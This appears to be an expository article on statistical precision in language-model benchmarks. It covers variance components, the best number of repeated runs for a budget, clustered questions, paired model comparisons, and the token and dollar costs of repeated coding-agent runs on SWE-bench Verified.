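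Mustahsan and colleagues, who take repeated runs seriously, also include the pooled formula in their recommended protocol for agent benchmarks. For GPT-5 on GAIA's middle level, with 86 questions and 64 runs of each, the formula would give a 95% interval of 1.3 points on either side of the score. Their results table gives 9.3 points, which matches a calculation from the averages for the 86 questions. An evaluator who followed the printed formula would therefore report an interval about one-seventh as wide as it should be for the population target.

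With the correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the LeetCode leaderboard at the 95% level. The three pairs they could separate had gaps of 8.3, 7.1 and 6.9 points, and the largest gap among the other 12 was 5.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the 16 models, but it came first in only 57% of the resampled benchmarks.

These comparisons use the same resampled problems for both models. This cancels some of the error from problem difficulty that the models share, so run-to-run randomness usually makes up more of the remaining error, as Wang found. The median ceiling of 1.34 therefore applies to single scores, not to differences between models.

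### The best number of runs for a budget

Sometimes the evaluator already has more questions than the budget can cover, so only the runs cost money. If the budget pays for R runs in total, then NK = R and the variance is B/N + W/R. The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the runs, and the first is smallest when N is as large as possible. One run per question therefore gives the lowest variance until every question has been used.

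In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs and B five times W, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 questions once each would lower it by a further 47%. Similarly, for human evaluation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many.

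New questions usually cost money, however, because someone has to write and check them. Let c_q be the cost of creating a question, c_r the cost of one run, and C the total budget. Each question costs c_q + Kc_r, so the budget pays for N = C/(c_q + Kc_r) questions. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

**variance = (B + W/K)(c_q + Kc_r)/C**

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: Bc_q, Wc_r, KBc_r and Wc_q/K. The first two do not depend on K. The third rises as K increases and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of runs is therefore

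**K = √(Wc_q / Bc_r)**

If the result is below 1, the evaluator should run each question once. A’Hern (2021), in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, gives the same rule for medical trials, with patients in place of questions and samples from each patient in place of runs.

Across the 14 LeetCode models, the median W is 0.051 and the median B is 0.180, which gives W/B = 0.28. This is slightly lower than the median of the models' individual ratios, 0.34. With W/B = 0.28, five runs per question are optimal when creating a question costs as much as 88 runs. At ten cents per run, the question would cost $8.80.

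A K somewhat above or below the best one increases the standard error only slightly. The table shows the size of the increase for the same ratio of W to B and the same total budget.

| Runs per question (K) | Question costs 10 runs | Question costs 88 runs | Question costs 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 2 | best | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 7.6% | best | 1.3% |
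| 10 | 23% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 49% | 5.6% | almost none (best is 17) |

Three runs are never more than 3% worse than the best choice in this table, even though the cost of a question varies by a factor of 100. Ten or twenty runs can be very wasteful when questions are cheap.

The cost of real questions varies even more than this. *A2RBench* (2026) estimates $25 to $50 for each visual puzzle in the ARC benchmark and $8 to $12 for each GSM8K word problem, compared with 1.6 cents for each of its own machine-generated problems. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, cost at least $566,296 for 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, or about $429 per task. Both sets of figures are rough estimates based on typical wages.

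Artificial Analysis reported an average cost of $3.76 per run for Fable 5.1 at its highest effort. At that price, a $429 task costs as much as 114 runs. If W/B were 0.28 there too, the best number of runs would be between five and six. The best number would be about 17 for a $10 word problem and a model that costs about a cent per answer, and one for a machine-generated problem at 1.6 cents.

These calculations assign the full cost of creating a question to one model, but a benchmark usually tests many. If M models share the questions, each model's share of the creation cost is c_q/M, and the best K falls by a factor of √M. With 16 models, a question that costs as much as 88 runs costs each model only as much as 5.5 runs, and the best K falls from five to about one. Someone building a benchmark for wide use should therefore spend more on questions than the single-model formula suggests.

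### Two or three runs to estimate W and B

The formula requires separate values of W and B, which a single run per question cannot provide. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend two or three runs even where repetition adds little precision. On their benchmark, they consider separating W and B a stronger reason to repeat runs than narrowing the intervals.

With two runs, the estimate of W is half the share of questions on which the runs disagree. If a model gets different results on 10 of 99 problems, W is about 0.051. The evaluator estimates B by subtracting W/K from the variance of the question averages.

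The estimates are rough. Zhou and colleagues estimated each model's ceiling from one half of the problems and compared it with the ceiling on the other half, using different runs. The average error was about 0.26 with two runs and between 0.18 and 0.25 with three. It was still 0.16 with all five runs, because the two halves contained different problems. These errors are large given that the median ceiling was only 0.34 above 1.

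A rough estimate of W/B is usually enough to choose K, since K depends on its square root. Suppose five runs are optimal but the evaluator's estimate of W/B is twice the true value. The formula would then give seven runs, which would raise the standard error by only 0.3% for the same budget.

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that many more runs are needed. Their estimates of the intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier GAIA levels and about 32 on the hardest. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64, mostly because their formula for B doesn't subtract W/K. If the true value were 0.56, their formula would give about 0.64 with two runs. Subtracting W/K would remove this bias, though an estimate from two runs would still be noisy.

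*Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, gives similar advice about rewording questions. It recommends at least three wordings per question, to estimate the variance between them, and then as many questions as the budget allows.

### When new questions resemble the old ones

Adding questions helps less when several share a source, such as a DROP passage, because a model that does well on one may do well on the rest. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measures the resulting loss of precision.

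Suppose a benchmark has m questions from each source, and let ρ now be the share of variance between questions that comes from differences between sources. Sharing sources then multiplies the variance of the score by

**1 + (m - 1)ρ**

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. It is the same expression as in the pooling error, with sources replacing questions and questions replacing runs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 book by Leslie Kish and notes that a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22.5% wider. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

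Qiu's main example of weak clustering is SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks in which an agent fixes problems in 12 real software repositories. Qiu estimated a ρ of about 0.037 from ten earlier public submissions to the benchmark. For 40 tasks, 20 from each of two repositories, the formula gives a design effect of 1.7, so they are worth about 24 independent tasks.

The actual loss was a little smaller. Across 119 other submissions, scores on such sets had a standard deviation 1.25 times that of scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks, so the sets gave about the same precision as 26 random tasks. The simple formula overstates the loss because it assumes an unlimited supply of repositories, whereas Qiu drew two from only seven with enough tasks. A version that allows for this predicted a ratio of 1.27. With five tasks from each of eight repositories, there was no loss.

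Clustering was much stronger (ρ = 0.74) on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of grade-school word problems from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Ten variants of each of ten templates have a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 different templates. More variants would hardly have helped, because even an unlimited number from ten templates would give only as much information as about 14 independent problems (10/0.74).

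This ρ happens to equal the median intraclass correlation for repeated runs in the LeetCode study, so a new variant of a GSM-Symbolic template adds proportionally about as little as another run of a LeetCode problem. By contrast, a new task from a repository already in SWE-bench Verified is nearly as useful as one from a new repository.

Translations fall between these two cases. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages. Miller found that allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions give the same precision as about 700 independent ones.

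The evaluator needs an estimate of ρ before choosing questions, and getting one can take many model calls. Qiu's pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560, more than the 1,600 in one full evaluation of 100 problems with 16 answers each. Such a pilot would be worthwhile only if the evaluator reused the estimate many times. On SWE-bench Verified the data already existed, and three earlier submissions predicted the loss nearly as well as ten. Qiu warns that ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so an estimate from one model may not suit another.

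A whole benchmark can also act as a single source. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks to see how well they rank models. They measure reliability as the squared correlation between the models' observed scores and the lasting differences the scores are meant to capture. For ranking models across varied agent tasks, they project a reliability of 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over nine. This projection assumes setting up the extra benchmarks costs nothing.

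Adding tasks of the same kind to a single benchmark helped much less. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.097. Much of the remaining error came from scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Most of the benchmarks in their main dataset had results from only two scaffolds, and a model that ranked high with one could rank lower with the other.

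## Comparing two models: 1,000 answers per question on MATH500

Most people who read benchmark scores want to know which of two models is better. Evaluators usually give both models the same questions, so the difficulty the models share cancels out of the gap between their scores. Repeated runs therefore help more than the LeetCode ceilings for single scores suggest. Unless stated otherwise, the target here is the gap between the two models' expected scores on the wider range of questions (the population target).

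### The variance of a paired difference

In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and averages the N differences. Models 1 and 2 have success probabilities p₁ and p₂ on a question, within-question variances W₁ and W₂, and between-question variances B₁ and B₂. Deriving the variance of the average difference takes three steps.

1. On one question, the average of K runs has variance p₁(1-p₁)/K for model 1 and p₂(1-p₂)/K for model 2. The two models' runs are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of these. Its mean over all questions is (W₁ + W₂)/K.
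2. The expected difference on a question, p₁ - p₂, varies from question to question. Write D for its variance. Then D = B₁ + B₂ - 2C, where C is the covariance of p₁ and p₂, which is large when the two models find the same questions hard.
3. As with a single score, the law of total variance adds the two parts, and averaging over N questions divides the sum by N.

**variance of the difference = (D + (W₁ + W₂)/K)/N**

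If each model answered a separate sample of N questions, B₁ + B₂ would replace D. Pairing therefore removes 2C/N from the variance without requiring more answers, but it does not change the W terms.

The variance ceiling for a difference is 1 + (W₁ + W₂)/D. Suppose both models have the same W and B, and their success probabilities have correlation r. Then D = 2B(1 - r), and the ceiling is 1 + (W/B)/(1 - r). If W/B is 0.34, the LeetCode median, the ceiling is 1.34 when r = 0, about 1.7 when r = 0.5 and 4.4 when r = 0.9.

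Under the fixed-set target, D drops out and the variance is (W₁ + W₂)/(NK). Pairing then gains nothing, and every extra run helps.

The standard error for the population target is the standard deviation of the N differences divided by √N. Calculating it this way requires both models' results on each question, which publishers often leave out. Miller notes that a reader can also calculate it from the two models' standard errors and the correlation between their question scores, and asks publishers to report that correlation.

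### The smallest gap a comparison can detect

An evaluator usually calls a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly that size, the observed gap will fall short about half the time. To exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable difference follows:

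**minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √((D + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂)/N)**

The two models can have different numbers of runs. For a fixed budget, the best number for each is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its W to its cost per run. If the models have the same W but one costs four times as much per run, it should get half as many runs.

Miller applies the formula to a benchmark of 198 questions, with W = 1/6 for both models and D = 1/9. Going from one run to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The table also shows the alternative of using the same number of runs on new questions.

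| Questions | Runs per question, each model | Total runs | Detectable gap, D = 1/9 | Detectable gap, D = 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 396 | 13.2 points | 12.9 points |
| 198 | 10 | 3,960 | 7.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 198 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 3,960 | 4.2 points | 4.1 points |

The last column corrects a slip in Miller's derivation of 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success probabilities. That correlation gives 2 × 1/12 × 0.5 = 1/12, while 1/9 requires a correlation of 1/3. The correction makes repetition look slightly better but doesn't change the order of the options.

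If another 1,782 suitable questions already exist, repeating the first 198 is a poor use of money, because even unlimited runs on 198 questions can't match one run on each of 1,980. If someone has to write the new questions, the better choice depends on their price. With D = 1/9, one run on each of about 609 questions would match the 7.5 points from ten runs on each of 198. That takes 411 new questions and saves about 2,740 runs, so repeating is cheaper once a new question costs more than about seven runs. A $10 word problem is far above that threshold for models that cost a cent per answer.

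The same formula gives the number of questions a new benchmark needs. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. But that example sets W to zero, which assumes the evaluator knows each success probability exactly. If W is 1/6 for both models, the benchmark needs about 3,900 questions with one run per question, or about 1,260 with ten.

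### How much difficulty do real models share?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. For the median pair, a paired test needed 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. The range was wide, from 1.33 to 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

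In 11 of the 40 published comparisons, the benchmark still had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% probability. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 points. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, where the p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good models. But the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect such a gap reliably.

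Kotawala also warns that several common sample-size calculators return the number of questions for each of two separate groups. A user who multiplies this number by one minus the correlation to account for pairing gets half the number of questions needed. For models scoring 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their marks, the result is 515 questions instead of 1,028.

These comparisons show how much pairing reduces the error, but with only one graded answer per question, they cannot show how much of the remaining error repeated runs would remove. Wang's study, first posted in December 2025, separates that part of the error from the rest on benchmarks with several answers per question. It compares every pair of models on each benchmark, but its plots omit pairs whose gap is too large to doubt.

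The first finding is that, with one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models near 50% on 500 questions, both are about 2.2 points. Readers can use this rule of thumb to judge many published gaps without question-level data. It also implies that pairing halves the variance, which is close to the reduction Kotawala measured.

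Wang explains the rule with a simple case in which two language models have the same success probability on every question. The probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters m and 1 - m, where m is the mean. Most questions are then either very easy or very hard, and W and B both equal m(1-m)/2. One score has variance (B + W)/N = m(1-m)/N. The difference between the two scores has the same variance, because D is zero and the two W terms add up to m(1-m).

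In this statistical model, unlimited runs would remove half the variance of a single score and all the variance of the difference between two models' scores. For real pairs of models, some variance in the difference would remain because question difficulty isn't perfectly correlated between them.

MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, gives the most precise measurement, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model. For typical pairs, W contributed about twice as much to the standard error as D. The ratio of their variances is therefore about four, so the ceiling for a difference is about 5. For two models near 50%, these figures give the following standard errors.

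| Runs per question (K) | Answers per model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 1.0 point |

The thousand answers per question were useful for measuring W and D. For comparing two models, ten runs give most of the benefit, and the other 990 reduce the standard error by less than 0.2 points. Getting the same precision as ten runs with only one run per question would take about 1,800 questions.

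Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems, for typical models that score about 50%. The last column below shows the standard errors multiplied by 2.80, because Wang's thresholds are only 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the measured gap would exceed the threshold only about half the time.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance | Gap detectable with 80% probability |
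|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| Unpaired, many runs | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, many runs | 1-2 points | 2-4 points | 3-6 points |

Pairing and averaging each help by about a third alone and by much more together. Averaging without pairing leaves B₁ + B₂, while pairing with one run leaves W₁ + W₂. An evaluator who tried only averaging could reasonably conclude that it wasn't worth the extra runs. In its Llama 3 report, Meta used unpaired intervals of about 7 points either side of each HumanEval score, and Wang notes that many of the report's comparisons are too close to settle that way.

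### Averaging over training checkpoints

Developers often compare two versions of a training method that differ in, for example, the data or the loss function. The resulting models are much more alike than two companies' finished products, so D is even smaller.

Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. The developers recorded one result per task at each checkpoint. One run scored higher throughout training, but the lead often reversed when Wang resampled the tasks separately for each run. With paired resampling, the z-score, which is the gap divided by its standard error, was 1.7. The z-score rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Two equally good runs would produce a z-score of 1.7 or more in either direction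 about 9% of the time, and 3.5 or more about once in 2,000 comparisons.

The variance formula predicts almost the same improvement. Wang estimates that the part of the standard error due to D was about one-sixth of the part due to W, so the variances were in a ratio of 1 to 36. Five runs would reduce the standard error to 47% of its single-run value and raise a z-score of 1.7 to about 3.6. Thirty-six runs would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

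Developers who already test each checkpoint can average the scores without running more tests. The result describes a stretch of training rather than one finished model, and it could hide a change in which model leads during that stretch. Some of the variation it averages out comes from changes in the model itself as training proceeds. *Signal and Noise*, which proposes ways to make benchmarks more useful for development decisions, defines a benchmark's noise as its sensitivity to this variation between training steps. Averaging checkpoints from one training run cannot show how a second run with a different random seed would turn out.

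Many developers skip the statistics and look at a chart of scores during training. If one version's curve stays above the other's, they conclude that it is better. Wang objects that every point on both curves comes from the same questions, so the chart doesn't show the error due to D. Two models could keep a steady gap for hundreds of steps because the benchmark happens to favour one of them. This method is reasonable only when D is known to be small, as it was here.

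### A low ceiling and a high one in the same data

Wang's published tables include 150 checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified. Unlimited runs would reduce the standard error of a typical single score from 2.2 points to 1.8, and that of a typical paired difference from 1.9 points to 0.22. The variance formula gives the values for intermediate numbers of runs.

| Runs per task (K) | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference |
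|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| unlimited | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |

The ceiling is about 1.5 for one score and about 75 for a difference. W differs only in counting two models instead of one. The variance that repetition cannot reduce is much smaller for a difference, because nearly all of B is difficulty that the checkpoints share, and this cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.99 between two checkpoints' success probabilities. On SWE-bench Pro, a related set of 731 tasks, the ceilings are about 1.5 and 36.

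Zhou and colleagues' low ceilings for single scores are therefore compatible with Wang's results, and their study contains a hint of the same effect. They ran each model with two prompts, which is also a paired comparison, and calculate that 99 problems with five runs each could not reliably detect a prompt effect below about 5 points. That implies a variance of about 0.032 per problem in the difference between the two prompts' scores. For a model with the median W of 0.051, about 0.020 of that variance (2 × 0.051/5) is randomness left after five runs. More runs would therefore noticeably sharpen a comparison of prompts, even on a benchmark where they barely improve a single score.

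An evaluator may need both kinds of precision. A company choosing between two versions of a coding agent could benefit from running each task ten times. But if it then wants to advertise the chosen version's expected success rate on software tasks in general, ten runs per task would give an estimate only slightly more precise than one run would.

### Estimating D from a few runs

We need an estimate of D to know whether more runs are worthwhile. The variance of the N differences between the models' question averages is too large an estimate, because it includes sampling noise and so estimates D + (W₁ + W₂)/K. With this estimate, even two models with identical success probabilities on every question would appear to have a positive D.

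The correction subtracts (W₁ + W₂)/K, just as estimating B for a single score requires subtracting W/K. If the software calculates each question's variance by dividing by K instead of K - 1, the correction subtracts the sum of the two models' mean variances divided by K - 1.

Wang tested this on MATH500 by drawing five answers per question and treating the full set of about 1,000 as the truth. Without the correction, the estimate of D had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The error is this large because the uncorrected estimate includes an extra fifth of W₁ + W₂. If W₁ + W₂ is four times D, the extra amount is 80% of D. Adding questions doesn't reduce this bias because it is the same on average for each one.

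The same omission would matter much less for a single score. With W/B at the LeetCode median of 0.34, the omission would inflate an estimate of B from five runs by about 7%.

On MATH500, an evaluator who used the uncorrected variances would calculate a ceiling of about 2.8 instead of 5 and might stop repeating runs too early. A corrected estimate can still be imprecise. Wang found that D was the hardest component to estimate, since it is usually the smallest.

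The error bar for the comparison itself should be based on the uncorrected variance of the N differences, divided by N. If the evaluator made five runs, the random variation left after those runs is part of the result's error. Using the corrected D would give the error bar for unlimited runs.

### Temperature, voting and unlike models

The benefit of repeated runs depends on the temperature, even when the precision of a single run does not. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total error for paired differences at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the error came from D at 0.2 and from W at 0.8, so repeated runs would help much more at 0.8. An evaluator who could do only one run would gain nothing by lowering the temperature, which supports Miller's advice to leave it alone. When models reasoned step by step before answering, W was the larger part of the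 error even at the low temperature.

A gap in average scores can also be real but have little practical importance. In an example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. One is right 60% of the time on every question and the other 61%. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to detect the 1-point gap reliably. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 375 runs per question. But a user could ask either model the same question many times and take the majority answer. With 101 votes per question, the models would score about 98% and 99%, and with more votes both would approach 100%. Both would also approach 100% if they started at 60% and 90%.

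Whether this matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone who takes the first answer benefits from the higher average. A team seeking the best benchmark score should compare the models after voting, since a change that raises the average may only do what voting would have done anyway. Wang still recommends averaging for most experiments on architecture or training methods, where the change is not aimed at a particular benchmark.

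Wang attributes the low values of D to current language models being trained on similar data by similar methods. The study found some exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance behave more like independent guessers, and their total error is larger than the rule of thumb predicts. Some Llama models gave unexpectedly consistent answers, probably because of faulty settings, so differences between questions made up a larger share of their error. A general model and a specialised theorem prover might also struggle with quite different problems. Their D could then be large, in which case new questions would help more than new runs.

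Related questions can also raise the error of a difference between two models, because one model may be better at a whole subject. When Kotawala allowed for the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved gaps between adjacent models in the top ten rose from four to six out of nine. Wang did not allow for such groups, although many SWE-bench tasks come from the same repositories. If one version of a model is better on some repositories, the true error that remains after unlimited runs is larger than 0.22 points, and the ceiling is lower than 75.

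## Coding agents: ten runs of SWE-bench Verified and what they cost

Wang's training checkpoints showed that repeated runs can make a comparison of two similar models on SWE-bench Verified much more precise. But in each run an agent has to work for a long time, which costs far more than one answer to a mathematics problem.

### What happens in an agent run

An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's requests and returns the output. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a real issue from a software project, such as a bug or a missing feature. The model asks to search a directory, open a file or run a test, then uses the output to choose its next command. When the agent stops, automated tests check whether its changes resolve the issue. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the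 computer when the run ends. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but it is graded on whether the reservation is in the database.

Much of the cost comes from rereading, because at every step the model receives the whole conversation so far, including the output of earlier commands. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 465,000 tokens over a 30-step run and about 1.8 million over a 60-step run. Discounts for recently processed text reduce this cost. Many agent tasks take more steps than this. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in business web applications, and six leading models averaged between 175 and 269 steps per task.

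### Twelve setups, ten runs per task

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified varies between passes through the 500 tasks. They tested three open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding), and Mistral's Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers recommend. Running every task ten times in each of these 12 setups produced 60,000 agent runs, which used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls.

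An average run therefore used about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls. No model in the study had a context window that large, so the total must count the same text again each time the model rereads it.

Each cell below gives the average score over ten passes, in percent, with the standard deviation of a single pass in parentheses.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 (0.7) | 23.9 (1.4) |
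| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 (1.2) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 (1.0) | 34.4 (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 (1.0) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 (1.1) | 34.9 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 (1.6) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran each task once before and once after a change could easily see a two-point improvement that the change did not cause.

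The standard deviation of the scores was at least as high at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature in every setup. The paper's abstract reports standard deviations "exceeding 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0", but the full results range from 1.0 to 1.8. Temperature zero also changed what the benchmark measured, since DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

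These standard deviations are about what the coin-toss picture predicts. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to a W of about 0.11 by the formula √(W/N). For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, that leaves a B of about 0.11 and a variance ceiling of 2. Ten runs per task would reduce the standard error for the population target from 2.1 points to 1.6. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the ceiling is about 1.35, and ten runs would reduce the error from 2.2 points to 1.9.

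The differences between the 12 standard deviations deserve little weight. If the true value were 1.5 points, an estimate from ten passes would fall between about 0.8 and 2.2 in 95% of cases, and 11 of the 12 estimates do. An evaluator with task-level results can do much better with fewer runs. When W is 0.11, two runs of the same task disagree on about 22% of tasks. Counting the disagreements between just two passes over 500 tasks gives the standard deviation to within about 4%, compared with about 24% from ten total scores. (The count would miss a fault that shifted a whole pass.)

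### How early two runs diverge

To find where the randomness enters, Bjarnason and colleagues compared the text of different runs on the same task and recorded the first token at which they differed. This token always came within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero, a small delay for a run of this length.

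One of their examples comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with a plan to "search for" the relevant class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first run then searched one file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code, put the method in the right place and passed.

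The researchers suggest that longer tasks will have more variable results because small differences have more time to grow. Their data don't test this, and an early split doesn't imply a different result. Nearly all pairs of runs had split by the 1% mark, yet at a W of 0.11, about 78% of pairs end with the same result. A very long task that an agent almost never completes adds almost nothing to W, even if the failed attempts differ widely.

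### How many runs a comparison needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of one pass. The difference between two agents' averages over K passes has a standard error of σ√(2/K), and, as in Miller's formula, the detectable gap is 2.80 times that at the usual 5% significance level. Solving for K gives

**K = 15.7 × (σ/gap)²**

The table shows the result, rounded up, for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the study. Bjarnason and colleagues published every row except the one for three points, which follows from the same formula.

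| True gap between two agents | Runs per task, σ = 0.7 | Runs per task, σ = 1.5 | Runs per task, σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 points | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each agent needs this many runs of all 500 tasks. At the median standard deviation, detecting a two-point gap takes nine runs per task, and detecting a one-point gap takes 36. One run per task reliably detects only gaps of about six points or more. At the stricter 0.1% significance level, detecting a two-point gap takes 20 runs. The column for 0.7 is risky to plan with because that value may be low by chance.

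The table applies to the fixed-set target, so it leaves out the error from sampling these 500 tasks rather than others. Suppose each agent has a B of 0.11 and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8. Even with unlimited runs, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the smallest reliably detectable gap on software tasks in general would be about 2.6 points. Reliably detecting a one-point gap would require a correlation of at least about 0.97. The correlation between Wang's checkpoints was higher than that, but the correlation between agents from different companies probably would not be.

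The formula also shows why a smaller task set doesn't make a comparison cheaper. Since σ² is W/N, multiplying K by N gives the total number of runs for each agent:

**KN = 15.7 × W/gap²**

The total number of runs needed no longer depends on N. With W at 0.11 and a gap of two points, each agent needs about 4,300 single-task runs, whether as about nine passes over 500 tasks or 86 passes over 50 tasks. The table shows 4,500 because it rounds up to whole passes. Using 500 tasks costs the same and estimates the population target much better.

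### The bill in tokens and dollars

One pass through SWE-bench Verified uses about 213 million tokens, at 426,000 tokens per run. Detecting a one-point gap between two agents takes 36 passes each, or about 15 billion tokens in total.

The cost depends heavily on the model. The best public price records come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that runs many agents through the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the project's later records by benchmark. For a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the median cost was $3.26 per task, and costs ranged from $0.08 for DeepSeek R1 to $32 for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort.

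The next table combines the median price with the runs needed when σ is 1.5 points.

| Gap to detect | Runs per task | Agent runs, two agents | Tokens | Cost at $3.26 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 | 0.9 billion | $6,500 |
| 3 points | 4 | 4,000 | 1.7 billion | $13,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 | 3.8 billion | $29,300 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 | 15.3 billion | $117,400 |

At 8 cents per run, the one-point comparison would cost about $2,900, and at $32 it would cost more than $1.1 million. The high figures are somewhat inflated because the leaderboard calculated costs at the full token price for one scaffold that received discounts for cached text. Groups with their own hardware use computing time instead of buying tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours on A100 graphics processors for the 40,000 runs of their two locally hosted models, or about five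 minutes per run. At that rate, the one-point comparison would take roughly 3,150 hours.

Prices per run have not fallen on every benchmark, because newer benchmarks have harder tasks and newer models work on them for longer. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal with the most expensive of three frontier models. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, has 66 command-line tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists the cost of a full evaluation for most models on the leaderboard, from about $100 for GPT-6 Luna to $9,600 for Sonnet 5. The published scores are consistent with five runs per task, or 330 runs in all. The leading model, Opus 5.5, would then have cost about $14 and used about 24 million tokens per run. If W were 0.1, detecting a one-point gap would take 15,700 runs of each agent, which would cost over $220,000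 for Opus 5.5 alone.

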